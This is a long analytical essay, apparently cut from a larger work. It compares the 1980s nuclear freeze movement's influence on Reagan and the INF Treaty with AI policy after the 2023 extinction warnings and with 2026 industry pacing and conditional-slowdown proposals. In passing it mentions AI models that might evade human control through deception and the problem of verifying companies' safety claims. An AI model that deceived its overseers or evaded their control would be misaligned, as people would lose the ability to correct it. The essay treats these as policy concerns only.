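In a January 1984 speech, Reagan said that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes him as adding, "I support a zero option for all nuclear arms". It was an election year, and his campaign strategist Richard Wirthlin later recalled that the public's fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability". But the speech was not just electioneering. Jack Matlock, who drafted most of it, said he wrote it so that Soviet leaders would take it seriously, and Reagan had apparently long disliked nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1983,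 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

### A new weapons programme in reply

The movement may also have encouraged a programme that its members hated, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan announced this plan to develop defences against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars", on 23 March 1983. The House had begun debating the freeze a week earlier, and was due to vote on the MX in May. Santese argues that SDI was partly an attempt to regain control of the debate. Reagan spoke of "freeing the world from the threat of nuclear war", language that the protesters could have used themselves. SDI let him offer frightened voters something more hopeful than an arms race without accepting a freeze.

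The timing and the language fit her argument but don't prove it. SDI surprised some of Reagan's advisers, which would be odd if it came from a coordinated plan to defeat the freeze. He may have wanted missile defences for their own sake and chosen a politically useful week to announce them. If the protests helped to bring about SDI, they also helped to create one of the main obstacles to an agreement, because the Soviets spent the next few years trying to restrict SDI.

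### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The treaty grew out of Reagan's "zero option", an offer not to deploy American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed theirs. Admirers of the freeze often count the treaty among the movement's successes, but Reagan proposed the zero option in November 1981, before the freeze was a national issue.

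European protesters had more to do with the zero option than American ones. On the night it was announced, a senior American official joked to one of their leaders that the idea had come from their banners. Thomas Graham, then an arms-control official, said the administration had made the offer to ensure that the talks failed so it could deploy the missiles. Others denied this, but Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had gone along with the zero option in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it. The proposal became a treaty six years later. People who were confident it was infeasible had made it publicly, so they could not easily withdraw it when the Soviets changed their minds.

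One explanation for the change of mind is American military pressure. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George Bush said in 1992, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has given a similar account. Their best evidence is that the United States began to deploy its missiles in Europe in late 1983 and then gave them up under the treaty, which also eliminated far more Soviet missiles. The critics who worried about bargaining power had a point, because a freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out and left the Soviet ones in place, at least until the two countries negotiated reductions.

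Military pressure does not explain why the Soviets refused the zero option for five years and then accepted it. The obvious change was that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. He and two senior colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American strength had intimidated them, though few politicians would admit to giving in. The freeze campaign was fading by the time of the treaty, so its strength can't explain the timing either.

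Wittner argues that the peace movement influenced Gorbachev himself. Gorbachev told an American newspaper in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups, but he had every reason to flatter that audience. Chernyaev's notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership in February 1987 are better evidence, because Gorbachev was talking to his colleagues. He told them that the Soviet Union should stop making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to SDI, and that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The notes don't show how much of that opinion was American, or how much the freeze campaign had shaped it.

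Other scholars who credit the movement are more cautious about the treaty. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who interviewed officials from the time, argued that protest had pushed American governments towards arms talks. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) emphasises how politicians took up the freeze and diluted it. At a Wilson Center event, a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted Wittner's argument but disagreed with him on important points. Henry Maar's more recent history uses declassified White House memos to show how worried Reagan's staff were. Cortright, who led a disarmament group in the 1980s, reviewed Maar's book and agrees with him about the movement's influence.

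The White House files are strong evidence about Reagan's language and the timing of his first offer, because officials wrote down their reasons within days. No evidence as direct links the freeze campaign to the INF Treaty. Wittner goes further, writing that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s because both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

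## AI policy in 2023 after the extinction-risk warnings

Reagan's staff left memos explaining why they responded to the freeze campaign as they did. The record for the AI warnings of 2023 is thinner, mostly speeches, press briefings and official documents. It shows fairly well which policies politicians were willing to discuss in March of that year and which they had adopted by December. It is much harder to tell whether the warnings caused the change, because ChatGPT had come out only four months before the first open letter and officials were already working on several of the policies.

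### What governments were already considering

In October 2022, the Biden administration published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out voluntary principles on safety, privacy and discrimination. The same month it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which showed it was already willing to slow AI development in a rival country. The European Commission had proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and European governments and legislators were still working on the text.

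The UK Government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, as news of the pause letter was spreading. It proposed a central team to monitor unlikely but severe dangers, such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". It did not propose new legal duties for the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, because it thought that too much responsibility would hamper innovation. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in CSER's *Response to AI Regulation White Paper*, was pleased that ministers were considering whether to monitor the computing power used for training and require reports on models above a certain size.

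British officials had already mentioned extinction risk in a government document and were considering reporting rules before either of the 2023 letters could have influenced them.

The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. She replied that the Blueprint already addressed many of their concerns, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Doocy then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide" (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). He quoted Yudkowsky's warning that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and remarked on Doocy's delivery.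 She announced nothing, but mentioned a "comprehensive process" at least five times.

The laughter was not necessarily dismissive. Doocy had phrased the question as a joke, and moments later Jean-Pierre said, "We are taking this very seriously."

### From Hinton's departure to Bletchley Park

On 1 May, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies. Boak (2023), in *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*, describes the meeting as part of a set of initiatives to protect people's rights and safety. Such a meeting takes more than three days to arrange, so the news of Hinton's departure almost certainly didn't prompt it.

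Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence if a company broke the rules. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. When a moratorium came up, Blumenthal objected, apparently without prompting from safety researchers, that scientists elsewhere would not pause and that America's adversaries were moving ahead.

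On 24 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later, all three executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

A reporter asked the White House about that statement on 31 May. John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, answered that AI held both promise and peril, and that "we're taking this extremely seriously" (transcript published by Rev, 2023). Kirby's words were almost the same as Jean-Pierre's in March, but this time nobody laughed. The reporter had asked plainly about a warning from dozens of experts, whereas Doocy had picked out one man's most alarming sentence.

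Britain moved fastest, with Sunak announcing on 7 June that it would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited experts' warning, made the week before, that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. By 12 June, Sunak was presenting Britain as a possible home for a global AI regulator, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). In July, Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI.

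On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications), describe their security measures, and share the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model at the time, are about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the requirement probably covered no existing model. The order gave officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, though its definition of the models that worried the government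 included those that might evade human control through deception.

Two days later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at Sunak's summit. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control, but they did not mention extinction or promise any limits. That week Britain launched an AI safety institute, which Sunak had announced a few days earlier, to study and test advanced models. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

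### Adopted, debated and refused

| Policy | March 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles or promises | Blueprint published | 15 companies had made commitments |
| Government institutes to test leading models | None | Announced in Britain and the United States |
| Reporting of the largest training runs | Under consideration in Britain | Required in the United States |
| Binding rules for general-purpose models | Under negotiation in the EU | Agreed politically in the EU |
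| Joint statement by rival powers on catastrophic risk | None | Signed at Bletchley |
| Licences for the most powerful models | A specialists' idea | Proposed by two senators, not adopted |
| International AI agency | A specialists' idea | Raised by the UN secretary-general, not created |
| Pause in training the most powerful models | Requested in an open letter | No government had agreed |
| Binding treaty limiting advanced AI | None | None |

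Licensing and an international agency are the clearest examples of ideas that politicians began to debate seriously but did not adopt. In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have required licences for the most sophisticated models. Support from both parties made licensing a respectable position in the Senate, but Congress did not pass a licensing law.

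In June, the UN was considering a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to the Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023). In July, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described a body that would administer agreed systems for monitoring and governing AI, as The Business Standard's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence* reports. As a first step, he set up an advisory board, which could recommend inspections but not carry them out. *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity* quotes him calling the board "the starting point" when he launched it in October.

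When the extinction-risk warnings came out in 2023, the Council of Europe was already negotiating a binding convention on AI and human rights, but the convention was never meant to limit how capable AI could become.

A pause on AI development was popular with the public, but no one in government took it up. Early in April, YouGov told about 20,000 Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, and 69% supported one. Soon after, Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated support at 51%. Joseph Overton's theory that politicians follow the public fits this case poorly, since majority support produced no bill. His defenders could answer that few voters cared much about the subject, and that people who told a pollster they supported a pause would not necessarily change their vote over it.

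The signatories of the March letter also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, require watermarks on AI-generated content and fund safety research. These requests were less famous than the call for a pause but more successful. By December, governments had taken at least a first step on each. This looks like what happened in the freeze years, when senators who would not vote for a freeze turned to the build-down. However, other people had proposed these measures before the letter, and no politician is on record offering them instead of a pause.

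### Whether the warnings caused the change

The best evidence that the warnings had influence is that powerful people cited them. On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the alarm over AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it, and that the world must take their warnings seriously (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). In October, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read it to an audience at the Royal Society and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

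Sunak came close to describing an elite signal when he gave the developers' warning as his reason for acting, while acknowledging that some experts thought the danger would never materialise. All three leaders mentioned the developers, whose alarm was more striking because they had an obvious interest in saying that their products were safe.

But the statement that von der Leyen and Sunak quoted contained no particular policy proposal, and all three leaders linked the experts' warning to something already under way. After quoting it, von der Leyen called for completing the AI Act, which her commission had proposed more than two years earlier. She also made a newer proposal, for a global scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. Guterres moved on within a minute to disinformation and hate speech, the subject of his briefing. Sunak used the statement to justify a safety institute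 and a summit, then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

The warning also became stronger as people passed it on. The signatories had asked only that reducing the risk be a priority alongside preventing nuclear war. Guterres paraphrased this to the press, saying that experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and the Oman Observer then reported the claim as his own view.

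Changes in official wording provide somewhat better evidence, at least for Britain. In May, the government said its £100 million taskforce on foundation models would help improve public services and also work on safety. In June, the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". By October, Sunak was describing the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. After the summit, in the government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a minister described the March white paper as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety", although its title mentioned only innovation.

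The funding had not changed, but its purpose had apparently shifted towards safety, and the shift continued after the statement. The timing doesn't show that the statement caused this. The government had acknowledged "existential threats" six days before the statement came out, after Sunak met three of its signatories, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei. They warned him in private and the world in public within the same week, and people who weren't at the meeting can't tell which had more effect on him.

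ChatGPT is an even bigger complication. Guterres told the Security Council that it had reached 100 million users in two months, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that he had been "shocked and impressed" by the new generation of AI. He had already been talking about AI at the UN for six years, so it was the technology that was new to him. The law firm RPC, in *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper*, also attributes the AI Act's revisions on foundation models to ChatGPT, and gives deepfakes as an example of what the revisions were meant to prevent.

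Polls support the same conclusion. In January 2023, before either letter, a Monmouth University poll found that about 55% of Americans worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. That large increase spans the whole period in which people were trying ChatGPT, reading about Hinton and hearing the experts' warnings. Polls asking the same question in March and June might have separated these influences a little.

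Stanford University's AI Index found 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2023, up from 1,247 the year before. The count doesn't separate concern about extinction from concern about essay-writing software, so it is weak evidence of whether the 2023 warnings influenced legislators.

Lobbying is another possible cause. The companies discussed the July commitments with the White House before making them, and Altman himself suggested licensing. Popular culture may also have played a part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found "plenty more to worry about". Reed was partly joking, but he was in a better position than most to know what influenced the president.

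The warnings probably mattered most to the British summit and its emphasis on loss of control. A British government impressed only by ChatGPT would more likely have held a summit about jobs, misinformation or economic growth. The case that the warnings led to the American reporting rule is weaker, because British officials had been considering something similar in March, and the warnings contributed very little to the AI Act's existence. Neither the warnings nor ChatGPT was enough to put a pause on the agenda, but the 2023 record does not show that researchers' doubts kept it off. Blumenthal's objection was about China and other countries, and he would have heard it regularly from his colleagues.

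### The case against extinction talk

Many AI researchers thought the warnings had changed policy for the worse. The most detailed version of this criticism is O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). He had worked on machine learning before he joined the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and he doubted superintelligence was close. Larger models had produced impressive results, but he pointed out that machine learning had seen many short-lived trends. Developers might run out of good training text or money for computing power, and their models still invented facts and failed at unfamiliar tasks.

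He preferred to see AI as the latest stage in a decades-long spread of mathematics and data into daily life. On this view, the problems of 2023 were mostly old ones about privacy, fairness and civil rights. He wanted leaders to ask whether fear of superintelligence was distracting from those problems, justifying costly policies and keeping important people out of the discussion.

O'Shaughnessy's evidence on attention was Altman's testimony and the July commitments. Altman had said that the licences he proposed were "not for what these models are capable of today", and O'Shaughnessy thought this let Altman avoid hard questions about privacy and copyright. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The executive order, issued after O'Shaughnessy's article, had a similar gap, since its reporting threshold was several times the estimated compute used to train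 GPT-4.

He warned that licences would make it harder for small companies and open-source developers to compete with the largest firms. He also feared that a belief in imminent superintelligence might push the US government into harsher restrictions on chip sales to China. Safety researchers should take this last point seriously, because an official who accepts that superintelligence is near, but is not convinced that it would be uncontrollable, has a stronger reason to race than one who has never heard of it.

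O'Shaughnessy's third complaint was that urgency moved decisions into bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including British trade unions, made a similar complaint in an open letter, which said the Bletchley summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

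Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, AI ethics researchers who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, had replied to the pause letter within days, on 31 March. They accused the signatories of fearmongering and hype about imaginary powerful minds, and wanted regulators to deal with harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. After Sunak's October speech, critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* said he still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), thought extrapolation was often no better than guessing at random.

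Some critics said the companies talked about extinction to protect themselves from competition. OpenAI's lobbying gave them some reason for suspicion. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. Altman asked Congress to regulate future models, but his company had resisted requirements on the ones it was selling.

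The theory that AI companies warned of extinction to get licensing rules that would shut out smaller rivals doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement. Neither was running an AI company, and Hinton had just given up a job at one. The theory also doesn't fit the results very well, because no government adopted licences. The companies instead got a set of promises that nobody could enforce, which was convenient for them but didn't shut out rivals.

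Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested the argument that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. This suggests that the public can worry about both at once. The experiments didn't include ministers, who may be unable to act on both if they have only one slot in the legislative timetable.

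Policy in 2023 gives the critics limited support. Executive Order 14110 also contained long sections on discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, and the AI Act mainly covered existing uses of AI. On the day she announced the American safety institute, Harris suggested that losing health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was "existential" for the patient. After the summit, four British academies argued in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that governments should address both immediate effects and existential risk. The critics had a stronger case in Britain, where the government focused on a safety institute and put off legislation on everything else.

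Those who thought in 2023 that AI progress might soon stall were wrong, as later models have shown. But a researcher could have fully accepted the extinction statement that year and still agreed with O'Shaughnessy that the July commitments required too little of products already on sale.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing the basis for the reporting requirement. Both safety institutes continued under new names without the word "safety". The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August.

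## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it needs before it develops more capable models. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change built doubt about whether others would stop into a policy, though this was a company setting its own rules.

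The rule makes sense for a single company, because one that stops alone may let someone less careful take the lead. But if the two leading companies both adopt it, neither pauses when they are level. If one is well ahead, it may pause, but only until the other catches up. The rule therefore prevents a pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

### How a conditional offer works

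A company that expects its rivals to keep going can say so and keep going too, stop anyway and hope they follow, or offer to slow down if they do. Its opinion of the rivals may be the same in each case, but the offer gives them something to accept or refuse.

Grace's payoffs for a race with a 50% chance of ruin show how much this can help. In that game, a player who simply holds back needs to be 80% confident that the rival will hold back too. Suppose the player instead holds back only until it catches the rival building. Let r be the chance that the rival builds, and v the chance of catching it early enough to build on equal terms. The conditional player then averages −r(10 − 4v), while a player who builds from the start averages −(1 + 5r). The conditional offer is at least as good when

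r ≤ 1 / (5 − 4v).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time (v) | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 100% | None |

These figures, which Grace did not calculate herself, show that a conditional offer is no better than blind trust if nobody can check it and requires no trust if everybody can.

Such an offer can even work in Grace's ordinary arms race, where building is normally the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that builds in secret gains nine units if the rival doesn't notice and loses one if the rival finds out and builds too. It can therefore expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below 90%.

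For such an offer to work, it has to specify who else must slow down, what counts as slowing down, and when it must start. Requiring every rival to slow down gives each of them a veto. If five rivals are each 80% likely to agree and decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 33%, while the chance that at least four do is 74%. A company could require only four to agree, but it would then have to accept the risk of whatever the fifth builds.

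If the company that made the offer also decides whether its rivals have met the condition, it can always find their efforts inadequate. Even sincere offers can deadlock, because if each company waits for the other to slow down first, neither will. They need a common starting date, or someone to collect the promises and announce them together, as the organisers of open letters do with signatures.

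Rivals have little reason to believe an offer to slow down if the company making it gives up nothing. A company that has fallen behind loses very little by proposing that everyone stop. The offer is more convincing if the company first makes a small sacrifice, such as accepting a delay or letting inspectors in, since a company that was bluffing would rather not do so. A large sacrifice defeats the purpose, because the company would then be slowing down alone.

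### The offers of June and September

Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival slowed down too, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, the blog of a software developer who uses the company's products. He called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". His comment is itself a doubt about feasibility, and if the other companies read the pledge the same way, none of them will take it up. But he has a point about the condition, because it let a single holdout release Anthropic from its promise.

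A law would bind everyone at once, including the holdout. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called that same month for government power to block dangerous models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September and called for the whole industry to slow down. Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) covered his argument. Six days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei took the phrase in his title from the employees' July letter, and said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

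Amodei also wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

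This is a doubt about whether a pause would have been useful, whereas the Berkeley experts doubted that one was possible. It is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but a weaker one about the other work a pause was supposed to allow. Negotiators could have spent 2023 working out how to inspect data centres, which did not require a deceptive model to study. Three years later, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment still described the science of verification as "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

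Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

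Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps depend on other people. This order is sensible because nobody can accept a conditional offer to slow down until there is a way to check whether a company has slowed down, and the evaluators were meant to provide one.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei acknowledged that outsiders were needed because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

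The companies have only partly kept the promise. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called it an excellent commitment but wrote that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had described, because both had trade secrets to protect and the arrangement was expensive and annoying.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has provided the best example so far of what evaluators can do. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before the pledge. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. An agreement on pace would need an estimate like this for every company that joined. But Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence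 METR had found most informative, which a rival would want to see when deciding whether to slow down.

### Why a few executives could not simply agree

Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models. Katja Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026) why their executives could not simply agree to slow down. Fewer people would have to agree than in almost any arms treaty. The question was more pressing by mid-September, because the heads of two of the leading companies publicly favoured a slower pace.

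Anton Leicht of Carnegie wrote that the industry first had to define a "paced" company and then find a way to check compliance. The definition could depend on the abilities of a company's models, the computing power it uses, or how it divides its resources between running old models and developing new ones. Few companies had engaged with Amodei's ideas in detail by then. In October, Altman presented OpenAI's staff with three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to get every developer to agree on one.

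Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competing companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Leicht mentions an argument that the president could use antitrust rules to block an agreement. Executives who wanted to avoid a commitment could also use the rules as an excuse, so a useful test of whether they meant their offer would be whether they asked the government for a clear exemption.

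Some companies had not agreed, and Leicht thought that if even one major developer carried on, the world would face almost as much risk as before. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source. Releasing a model is not the same as training a more dangerous one, but a company waiting for a sign that Google had slowed down would not have found one in these releases.

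So part of the answer to Grace is that the executives agreed on a direction, but not on anything that one of them could accuse another of breaking.

### How governments answered

President Trump opposed it. Axios reported that by 14 September he was saying the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The next day, Leicht judged that Trump was not interested in pacing and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

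On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to the Associated Press, Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord brought in companies, including Google, that had made no pledge of their own and that the executives had not managed to bring in by themselves. But it contains nothing like a condition for slowing down, and signatories would face no penalty for ignoring it.

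Beijing's first answer was also no, with China's foreign ministry describing Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thought the reply partly reflected China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and that Beijing might change its mind as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. This is prudent for the United States, because a larger lead makes slowing down less frightening. But to China, the United States would be proposing that both countries hold back while it keeps restricting China whatever China does. The offer would be more attractive to China if accepting it led the United States to ease those restrictions.

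Trump and Xi Jinping met later in September. Before the meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Its full title adds "Don't count them out either", and this mixed forecast was about right. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Two months later, when Amodei listed what the White House had done with China, he praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation but named no limit on training. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and officials who use it may come to trust each other a little more, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

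China's refusal may matter less than it seems. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with rules inside the United States and extending them abroad later. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation, and may also steal algorithms or the models themselves. If American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a Chinese company that had been following could start to lead. Still, the argument weakens the claim that an American slowdown is pointless unless China agrees first.

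### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published essays within hours of each other. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

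Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap. But Anthropic has continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

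Under the essay's other new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei concedes that the wait is short but says it prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. He wants Congress to require every company at the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days.

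The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait is considerable at the current pace of model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished training new models at similar intervals, a 14-day wait would take up less than a third of each interval. A 60-day wait would be longer than the interval, so each model would be barred from helping with the next one. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, and these two models belong to different product lines.

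OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold. As Reece points out, Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to get, rather than how fast it advances, which is Amodei's concern.

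Altman and Brockman also made the usual argument for shared standards, which is that they would avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", in a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause in training its most capable models hurt its competitive position. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to commit to the same.

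| Proposal | What it depends on | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | The evaluators, who do not see everything |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Nothing | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Nothing | Nobody named |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress | Whoever enforces the law |
| OpenAI's limits on capability | Agreement among companies | Nobody named |

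Between June and November, Anthropic moved from a large promise that depended on every rival to small steps it could take alone. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a true conditional offer, but a rival could not accept it as written because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, it does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

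OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, which the company considers the closest thing to a model's IQ. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also could not verify the figures, because they would come from OpenAI's internal code.

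### Infeasible and undesirable

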